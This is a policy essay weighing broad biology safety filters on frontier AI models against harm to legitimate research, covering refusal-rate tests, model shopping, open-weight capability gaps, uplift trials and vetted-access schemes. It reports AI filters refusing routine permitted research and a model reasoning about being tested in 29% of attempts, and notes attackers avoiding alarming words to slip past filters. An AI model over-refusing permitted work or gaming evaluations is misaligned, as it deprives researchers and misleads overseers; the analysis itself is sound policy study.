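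A model can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing many more harmless ones. SecureBio tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026 and again in July, after its safeguards had changed. The share of high-risk requests it refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless requests it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. But the trade-off may be harder to avoid when models are more cautious. In the first round of tests, every model that refused more than 90% of high-risk requests also refused at least 10% of harmless ones.

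More troublingly, *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that nearly every system refused routine research tasks more often than disguised hazardous ones. Most of the refusals came from the companies' filters. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. Systems refused the routine tasks more often partly because the test was designed so that those tasks contained alarming words and the hazardous ones didn't. Such cases are probably rare in ordinary use, but a careful attacker would also avoid alarming words, so the test imitates that threat reasonably well.

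LatchBio's results for the six classifiers are weaker evidence about commercial systems such as Anthropic's, because those systems combine several kinds of safeguard and developers trained most of the six classifiers to detect harmful content in general.

These tests suggest that filters work much better against people who ask openly for dangerous information than against people who hide what they are doing. That is a problem for Anthropic, which broadened its filter because of skilled groups whose work looks like ordinary research. But none of the three tests covered Fable 5, and a filter that blocks most research biology should also catch much of the concealed work, because it doesn't depend on identifying the hazard.

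### How much research is lost?

Nobody seems to have measured how much research these blocks delay or prevent. SecureBio lists the real-world burden on scientists among the questions it still has to study. Weidener and colleagues call it an open question whether cautious filters prevent meaningful uplift or mostly hinder legitimate work.

A refusal rate doesn't measure how much work researchers lose to broad blocking, because the loss depends on what they do next. 1,000 blocks waste about 17 hours in total if each researcher gets a good answer from another model within a minute, but 1,000 working days if each block ruins a day's automated work.

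Anthropic's own exercises suggest that Mythos 5 can save scientists weeks of planning over working without AI. But a researcher blocked by the filter can still use Opus, so the relevant comparison is between the two models. A company could measure the difference by giving half of a group of known researchers the unfiltered model and recording how long each half takes to finish its work. Until someone does this, critics will have little evidence of how much science is lost, even though they have good evidence that filters interrupt scientists.

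### Secret tests and errors in a public one

The biologist also objected to the evidence behind Fable 5's filter. Anthropic publishes its models' scores on biological risk tests, but the biologist could not inspect the questions, the exact settings or the models' answers. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the tests measure danger, and the biologist doubted that a multiple-choice virology exam does. The biologist argued that people should expect good tests from a company that uses them to justify strict blocking and government regulation.

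Publishing such tests could help an attacker, and a model trained on the answers would get a misleadingly high score. SecureBio and LatchBio also restrict access to their full tests. But Anthropic could show the questions to independent biologists without publishing them, much as the outside reviewers of its Mythos 5.1 decision recommended.

As an indirect check on Anthropic's standards, the biologist examined BioMysteryBench, the company's test of biological data analysis, and found several apparent errors within an hour. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes in it were from mice. Another asked for a complete species name from a standard database, but the answer key gave a name that the database did not list as the species. In two others, the correct samples formed a suspiciously neat sequence, and an AI model the biologist consulted gave different answers.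 The biologist had not checked every question and accepted that some of these criticisms might be mistaken.

These errors are a good reason to want outside checks, but they don't show that Anthropic exaggerates the danger. BioMysteryBench measures useful skills rather than risk, and the private risk tests may be better made. A wrong answer key tends to lower a capable model's score, because its correct answers get marked wrong. If the risk tests had similar errors, Anthropic would be more likely to underestimate its models than overestimate them.

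### Alarm and regulation

The biologist feared that dramatic warnings would lead governments to regulate too heavily. Soon after Fable 5's release, Amodei published an essay that compared AI's geopolitical importance with that of nuclear weapons. He wrote that governments should have the power to block a model if an outside assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks.

The biologist replied that people built nuclear weapons to kill, whereas companies generally build technology to satisfy customers. Nearly all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants strict regulation of a new one should have to show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. The biologist's example was cryptography, which the United States once controlled as a munition. The worst outcome would be a law requiring every new model to have a filter like the one Fable 5 launched with. Anthropic corrected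 part of its mistake within two months, but a law could take much longer to change.

Fable 5's withdrawal in June partly supports this fear. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model. But the order was probably about cyberattacks, so the episode is weak evidence that warnings about biology lead to harsh rules. SecureBio drew nearly the opposite lesson, that officials improvised because they had no established way to judge the model and should build one before a similar alarm in biology.

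### Moving to another model

The argument against a broad filter's effectiveness rests on marginal risk. A filter on Fable 5 doesn't affect other models, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce a filter on it. If an open-weight model gives similar help, the filter mostly moves people from Fable 5 to that model.

Suppose an attacker has a 6% chance of success with Fable 5, a 5% chance with the best open-weight model, and a 1% chance without AI. Leaving aside the fallback model, a perfect filter on Fable 5 would cut the attacker's chance from 6% to 1% if there were no alternative. If every blocked attacker switched to the open-weight model, the filter would cut the chance only to 5%. If a fifth of them gave up on AI and the rest switched, the average would be 4.2%. The filter's benefit depends on how much better Fable 5 is than the alternatives and on how many blocked attackers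 switch.

Someone refused by one model can probably switch to another easily. SecureBio calls this "model shopping" and notes that it takes no technical skill beyond knowing which models exist. In *BioTIER*, the most permissive model gave a substantive answer to 95% of the high-risk requests, and six permissive models together answered 97.5%. But SecureBio did not check whether the answers were correct or useful, so these figures are an upper limit on the share of requests that got correct, useful answers.

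In one of Anthropic's five cases of possible misuse, the developer of a service began sending biology requests to more permissive models.

However, this argument also weakens the complaint that the filter harms research. If an open-weight model is nearly as good as Fable 5, a drug developer can also switch to it with little loss. The filter can do great damage to research while barely hindering attackers only if attackers can switch more easily than researchers. That may be true, since a drug company might forbid its staff to put confidential data into an unfamiliar model, and an attacker has no such rule. But critics haven't shown how often this happens.

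### How far behind are open-weight models?

People have worried about an open-weight model with dangerous biological abilities since at least Claude Opus 4. *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) warned that other developers would soon match that model and might not take the same precautions. Adler, who had led tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's preview.

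Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in general ability range from about four to eight months. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. That average is probably too low. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a newsletter, points out that Epoch AI used a generous definition of catching up and that companies keep some of their best models private. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

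CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 using public and private tests and found it was about eight months behind. The gap was much smaller in natural science. On a test of expert-level scientific reasoning, it scored 74%, against 79% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI did not test help with biological misuse.

Other government comparisons have focused on cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well behind the best recent models.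 Neither organization appears to have published a similar estimate for biology.

The best public evidence on biology comes from developers and independent testers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models on several SecureBio tests. In April, SecureBio had given similar tests to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, a closed model.

| Subject of the test | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 | A score that beats the typical expert |
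|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 59.3% | 56.2% | 33% |
| Human pathogens | 61.0% | 64.7% | 31% |
| Rare expert knowledge | 47.9% | 53.2% | 14% |

On these tests, the best open-weight models of late 2026 scored close to a leading closed model from the spring. The comparison is rough because Reflection and SecureBio ran the tests separately and may have used different versions or graders. Kimi K3, which had the top score in two of the three subjects, may also do worse in real use than on tests. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found signs that the model was reasoning about being tested in 29% of its attempts at ordinary research tasks, nearly eight times the rate of any other model, though this does not prove that its biology scores are too high.

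Expert-level written knowledge is therefore already available in models that nobody can filter. Blocking the same knowledge on Fable 5 probably achieves little, except against people who don't know about the alternatives. The comparison provides less evidence about advanced research, and it does not include Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

### The Beam trial

Reflection also tested how much Beam, its first open-weight model, would help novices. An outside company recruited 20 people with no scientific education and no more than an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a past pandemic virus, with no help except the model. An expert graded the plans against 14 requirements.

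The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection said the difference was not statistically significant and concluded that neither model gave novices "material bio uplift".

The trial is too small to show which model helps more. If the two models were equally useful and three of the 20 people scored above zero, at least two of them would be in the Kimi K3 group half the time. The trial also cannot rule out that a model occasionally gives a novice a lot of help. One high score in ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%.

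The trial had no group with only the internet, so it did not measure uplift in the usual sense. The low scores suggest that the models gave most people little help, but they do not show how the person who scored 56 would have done without Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledged that the trial left out hands-on skill and access to materials, and said it had begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

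Reflection wanted to know whether Beam would add to the risk from existing open-weight models, so Kimi K3 was a sensible comparison. The trial does not show whether Fable 5's filter is pointless, because it included no leading closed model. Reflection's method can also hide a large total increase in risk, since the baseline moves as new models are released.

### What a few months are worth

Defenders of filters reply that a delay is useful even if open-weight models catch up. The biologist accepted that restrictions could delay wider access to the best abilities, but said a delay of less than a year would have no practical effect. The two sides therefore disagree more about the value of the delay than about its length.

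In one scenario, Righetti estimated that AI help would raise expected epidemic deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. A filter that delayed this increase by eight months would prevent about 8,000 expected deaths, and a four-month delay would prevent about 4,000. These figures assume that the filter works perfectly until an equally capable open-weight model appears, and they depend on a scenario that Righetti considered very uncertain.

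A delay is worth more if people use it to prepare. SecureBio points to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic gave to selected companies and government agencies before releasing a related model to the public. The recipients used the time to find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems. SecureBio thinks this succeeded only because one company chose to act responsibly. Preparation may also be slower in biology, because eight months is a short time to build up stocks of vaccines or protective equipment, while a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days.

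### Help that weaker models cannot give

A small gap in average scores could hide a large difference on the tasks that matter most. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for RAND by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many biology tasks no longer separate better models from worse ones. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. An open-weight model could therefore match a closed one on most questions and still fail at the work that would give a skilled team new abilities.

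This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the scores in the table. It also fits Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 could give harmful users help they could not find elsewhere. But Ellison and colleagues studied benchmarks, and the tasks that are difficult on a benchmark may not be the ones that limit real attackers. Anthropic has not published a trial comparing people's attempts at the same biological work with Mythos 5 and with the best open-weight model.

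The reply supports filtering advanced research much more than it supports filtering school biology. If the strongest models are dangerous because of what only they can do, there is little reason to block questions that many free models answer well. The main reason to block them would be that the classifier could not reliably distinguish school biology from advanced research.

### Does extra effort deter people?

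Blocking may also discourage people who could find another model but don't bother. It is most likely to affect novices. After testing GPT-5.5 with its biology filter off, SecureBio found that the model often gave general ideas but withheld practical details. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much the model helped novices, though experienced people could still benefit from the general direction. Even novices who switch may end up with a model that makes more mistakes, and they may not be able to spot them.

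Extra effort does much less to stop the well-resourced groups that Anthropic had in mind when it broadened Fable 5's filter. A group that can pay scientists for years can also try several models or modify an open-weight one. Switching to an open-weight model may also make everyone else less safe, because a company can investigate suspicious activity on its own service but cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded.

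There is little evidence on how often any of this happens. Anthropic can count blocked requests, but it can't tell whether a blocked user gave up, turned to a textbook or opened another company's model. Critics also can't show that most harmful users switch, since their best example is a single service.

A trial could at least test how much people lose by switching models. Researchers could give biologists a difficult but harmless project and randomly assign them to use Mythos 5, Fable 5 with its filter, the best open-weight model, or the internet alone. If the biologists did as well with the open-weight model as with Mythos 5, filtering Fable 5 would offer little protection against people willing to switch. If those with Mythos 5 did far better than everyone else, the filter would be denying valuable help to both attackers and the scientists it blocks.

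## Could vetted access or other controls allow a narrower filter?

Vetted access gives a company information about users that their requests don't contain. The company keeps a strict filter for the general public and loosens it for users whose identity, institution and purpose it has checked. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this for biology.

### Why vetting may not help everyone else

Suppose 100,000 people want help with research biology and 10 of them, or one in 10,000, intend harm. A vetting programme admits 80% of the honest people and one of the 10 attackers. About one in 80,000 of the admitted users then intends harm, compared with about one in 2,200 of those not admitted.

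Under the decision rule, the company can therefore answer more requests from admitted users. Requests from everyone else are now more likely to be harmful than before, because most attackers are still in that group. A needless block may also do less harm to this group on average, since many of the professionals who most needed the stronger model are now among the admitted users.

Vetted access supports a narrower filter for the people it admits, but if anything it strengthens the case for a broad filter on the public. This is a reasonable compromise if most honest researchers can get access. If few can, the company can use vetted access to justify broad blocking even though the filter still blocks most of those researchers.

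Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's public filter in August 2026 without relying on vetting, since it had not yet opened its programme to scientists.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic had already exempted some users from its earlier, narrower filters. Staff vetted them by hand, checking whether each user's organisation was legitimate, whether it followed company policies and how well it protected its information. In July, Anthropic (2026) told applicants for its rare disease research grants that projects affected by the biology classifiers might qualify for exemptions.

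In September, Anthropic announced a more formal programme, developed with the US government, and said it expected to open enrolment soon. By November, life scientists could apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Those who pass can use the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.2. Cybersecurity teams can also get looser safeguards on cheaper models such as Opus 5.5, but Anthropic's product page lists no such option for biologists. The page also doesn't list the criteria that applicants must meet.

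Anthropic continues to monitor vetted users. By default, it keeps their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. This could deter a drug company that guards its unpublished compounds, so Anthropic is developing a system that automatically monitors records stored on the customer's infrastructure. Until that system is ready, some cybersecurity customers can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic stores nothing. The product page lists no such exception for biologists.

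### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has several programmes with different conditions, which it describes in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, *Life science research special access program* and *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

| Programme | Who may apply | What opens |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose research purpose fits their mission | OpenAI's mainline models, for approved biology work |
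| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with a business agreement, and academic labs at US universities through a separate plan | OpenAI's most capable models for life science research |
| Special access programme | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers and government partners | Advanced capabilities for biodefence work |

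Trusted Access for Biology Research has the most detailed public terms. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organisation's behalf. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health, data analysis and supervised teaching, but the organisation may do only the work it described in its application.

OpenAI leaves much of the oversight to its customers. It asks organisations to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Most must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms.

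Vetted users still face some restrictions. OpenAI's special access programme blocks answers associated with weaponisation "or other acute risks" and monitors for abuse.

Neither company appears to have published how many organisations or scientists it has admitted. In September, Anthropic said only that access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to "a small set of vetted organizations", including those doing cybersecurity. Programmes with lighter checks can reach many more people. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, with eligibility based on a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution. To show that vetting reduces the burden of a broad filter on researchers, the companies would need to publish how many researchers apply, how many are admitted, how long they wait and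 where they work.

### Judging the scientist

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that companies should focus more on who uses a biological AI tool than on what it produces. Software can compare a new protein with known dangerous ones, but it can't reliably predict whether an unfamiliar protein would be harmful, so a filter must either block a lot of harmless work or miss new threats. It is easier to check whether someone works at a real laboratory and has a good reason to use the tool.

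One proposed three-tier scheme is modeled on the rules against money laundering, which require banks to verify customers and watch for suspicious transactions.

1. A research institution vouches for its scientists, and the company decides which institutions to trust. The company also refuses anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction for a biological weapons offence.
2. Software screens the tool's outputs for similarity to known pathogens or hazardous functions, and people review what it flags.
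3. The company watches for patterns over months that don't fit the user's stated research. A person must review the evidence before the company suspends anyone.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the second tier with two users whose outputs resemble virus proteins. One has said they are developing an influenza vaccine, so a reviewer lets the work continue. The other has said they are analysing mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy, so the company investigates further.

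In the example, the company still has to examine the content to notice the mismatch, so knowing the user doesn't replace judging the content. But it does let the company ask a question where an ordinary filter would refuse, which makes false positives much less disruptive. The scheme needs enough reviewers, though. If 10,000 vetted scientists each triggered one flag a week and each review took 15 minutes, the company would need more than 60 full-time reviewers.

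Feldman and colleagues write about specialised tools for tasks such as protein design, and contrast them with chatbots, which many people use for ordinary purposes. Few people outside a research institution need to design a genome, but millions ask a chatbot about their health. Their argument is therefore good grounds for vetting access to the research biology that Fable still restricts, but not for vetting students who want to know how a virus reproduces.

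### More than two levels of access

A company can choose a level of vetting between a full institutional check and none. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, proposes four risk levels for specialised tools. It would let anyone download tools at the lowest level and require users of riskier tools to meet stricter criteria.

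The checks would also depend on how people access the tool. A developer that runs it on its own servers can monitor users, keep the safeguards in place and withdraw access. Carter and Butchello would allow lighter checks for a hosted tool than for the same tool as a download. They think this can widen access, because a developer that can monitor users needs less proof beforehand that they are trustworthy. Some of the experts they interviewed said that basic checks on users would also make it harder for AI agents to operate a biological tool unnoticed.

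Fable and Mythos are hosted models, so the same reasoning supports a middle level for moderately risky biology. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) suggests verifying users through a commercial identity check or an existing ORCID account, a standard identifier for scientists. This would have a one-time cost of under $2 per user. Riskier subjects would require an existing certification, such as official permission to handle dangerous pathogens.

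An identity check reveals little about intent. Its main purpose is to leave a record for investigators and deter people who fear being traced. That might be enough for work just outside the dangerous category, where the chance of harm is already low. A middle level of access could therefore narrow the filter for far more people than institutional vetting does, including independent researchers and students. It is probably the most promising option that neither company seems to have tried widely in biology.

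*BioTIER* also recommends different levels of access for different content. Everyone could ask about harmless biology. Verified scientists under institutional oversight could also ask about one of the paper's two high-risk categories, but almost nobody could ask about the other. Even verified scientists would face limits on the pathogens and toxins that governments regulate most strictly.

### Researchers outside the system

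A vetting programme can exclude honest researchers because of where they work. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a virologist in Taiwan complained that the company's models refused to help with their research. The virologist was using a personal account, and their university had no institutional one. In another thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user thought trusted access was available only in the United States, or was at least hard for individuals to get.

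These two complaints don't show how often this happens, and the second may be partly mistaken. OpenAI's trusted access form has no stated rule against foreign organisations, and it accepts applicants without an existing OpenAI account. But the virologist would still need someone with authority to sign for the university, accept possible legal costs and confirm that it had controls against insider threats. A large drug company has lawyers and security staff for this, but a small university in a poorer country may not, and an independent researcher has nobody to sign. GPT-Rosalind's academic plan is open only to laboratories at US universities.

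Feldman and colleagues propose letting institutions sponsor outside researchers and take responsibility for them. This would help researchers with good connections, but an institution that could lose its own access has a reason to refuse strangers. Feldman and colleagues would also treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, which seems unfair to a researcher who was refused only for being unknown.

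Carter and Butchello make fair access one of their two main principles and want criteria that honest users can meet "even under diverse circumstances". Companies could accept evidence other than an institutional contract, such as past publications, references from known scientists or a supervised trial period. Staff would need time to check each alternative, so the public filter will probably remain an obstacle for some good researchers.

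### Credentials and intent

Checking credentials can confirm that someone is a scientist, but it can't establish that their project is harmless. The September 2026 misuse cases all involved scientists, and Common Dreams reports that Anthropic suspected each group of hiding its location and identity, having ties to a government or military in a banned country, or both. An identity check might have kept them out because of where they worked, without assessing what they intended.

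Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution. They expect vetting to work best against lone attackers, who would struggle to get an institution to vouch for them, and less well against the well-resourced groups that were Anthropic's main reason for broadening Fable's filter. A state that can build a laboratory can probably also produce a convincing application. Vetting would still force it to spend time and leave records, and a company could compare the application with the work that followed.

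Vetting can also miss malicious insiders, because a company mostly vets organisations, which then choose the individual users. If it admitted 500 organisations with 200 users each, it would give 100,000 people access after checking 500 applications. If one in 50,000 of them intended harm, the programme would include two attackers. Monitoring may catch someone whose requests suddenly change, but Feldman and colleagues concede that slow, careful misuse is hard to detect.

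A vetted insider could also do more damage than a member of the public, because they have training and a laboratory. In the example of 100,000 people, harmful intent was eight times less likely among the people admitted by vetting than in the whole group. If a harmful answer to one of them had ten times the expected loss, this would outweigh the benefit of vetting, unless needlessly blocking them also did more harm. It usually would, since their work depends on the model. Even so, the risk from insiders is a good reason to keep blocking help with weapons for vetted users, as OpenAI does.

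### Who decides

Vetting gives companies power over who can do some kinds of science. OpenAI can suspend an organisation at its "sole discretion" without a refund, and its terms do not mention an appeal. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company suspend users it suspects of breaking its rules. A company needs to act quickly when it sees signs of misuse, but a laboratory could lose a tool it had planned a year's work around.

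Feldman and colleagues want companies to share lists of the people and institutions they exclude, so that someone banned by one company can't move to the next. This would make bans more effective, but it would also make mistaken bans much more damaging. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each company, which is a serious gap if one company's error could shut a scientist out of every major model.

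SecureBio wants a national standard under which unverified users would not get advanced biological capabilities by default. Companies now decide largely on their own, which has produced a mix of broad restrictions, private judgments and open releases. A common standard could let a scientist qualify once for every model, and it could stop a company from attracting customers with weaker checks. SecureBio does not say what the criteria should be or who should decide that a model has become dangerous.

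The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States, is a precedent for vetted access. The law bars certain people, the Justice Department assesses security risks, and registered institutions control access day to day. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a company would not be solely responsible for investigating scientists and deciding whom to trust. The government would need staff to run it, but CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warned that proposed budget cuts threatened CAISI and its parent agency, both obvious candidates to write the standard.

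A government can also restrict access more tightly than a company. After Mythos 5's withdrawal in June, Anthropic restored it to "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval. A standard with the same priorities would do little for the virologist in Taiwan. It would also cover only part of the field. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries.

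### Controls outside the filter

Developers can leave selected material out of a model's training data. *BioTIER* recommends this for its most restricted category, in addition to refusals. Unlike a filter, this protection remains when people download an open-weight model, although someone with the missing data could restore the knowledge through further training. But vetted vaccine developers lose the same knowledge as attackers. The data also has to be removed before training, so this can't help with a model that is already in use. A model may work out some of what is missing from the biology it did learn, or find it with a search tool. If tests with the filter off showed that a model lacked the knowledge needed for known weapons, its developer could justify a smaller safety margin around that subject. Data removal would not justify opening research biology to everyone, because advanced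 research draws on broad biological knowledge and general reasoning, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for scientists.

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders and customers before shipping. This protects against misuse of every AI model, including open-weight ones, and *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) called it "particularly promising". If screening stopped 90% of attacks, with or without AI help, the expected loss from a harmful answer would fall to a tenth, and an AI company could reasonably answer requests that were about ten times as likely to be harmful. Current screening falls well short of that. Harvard's Belfer Center points out that US rules have improved screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier, so attackers can look for one with weak screening. Feldman and colleagues add that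 people can still share dangerous designs or order from abroad, and that some attacks need no synthetic DNA. Binding rules for all suppliers, with regular independent tests, would be a good reason to narrow the filter for work that depends on synthetic DNA, but the present system is too limited to justify this because it is partial and voluntary.
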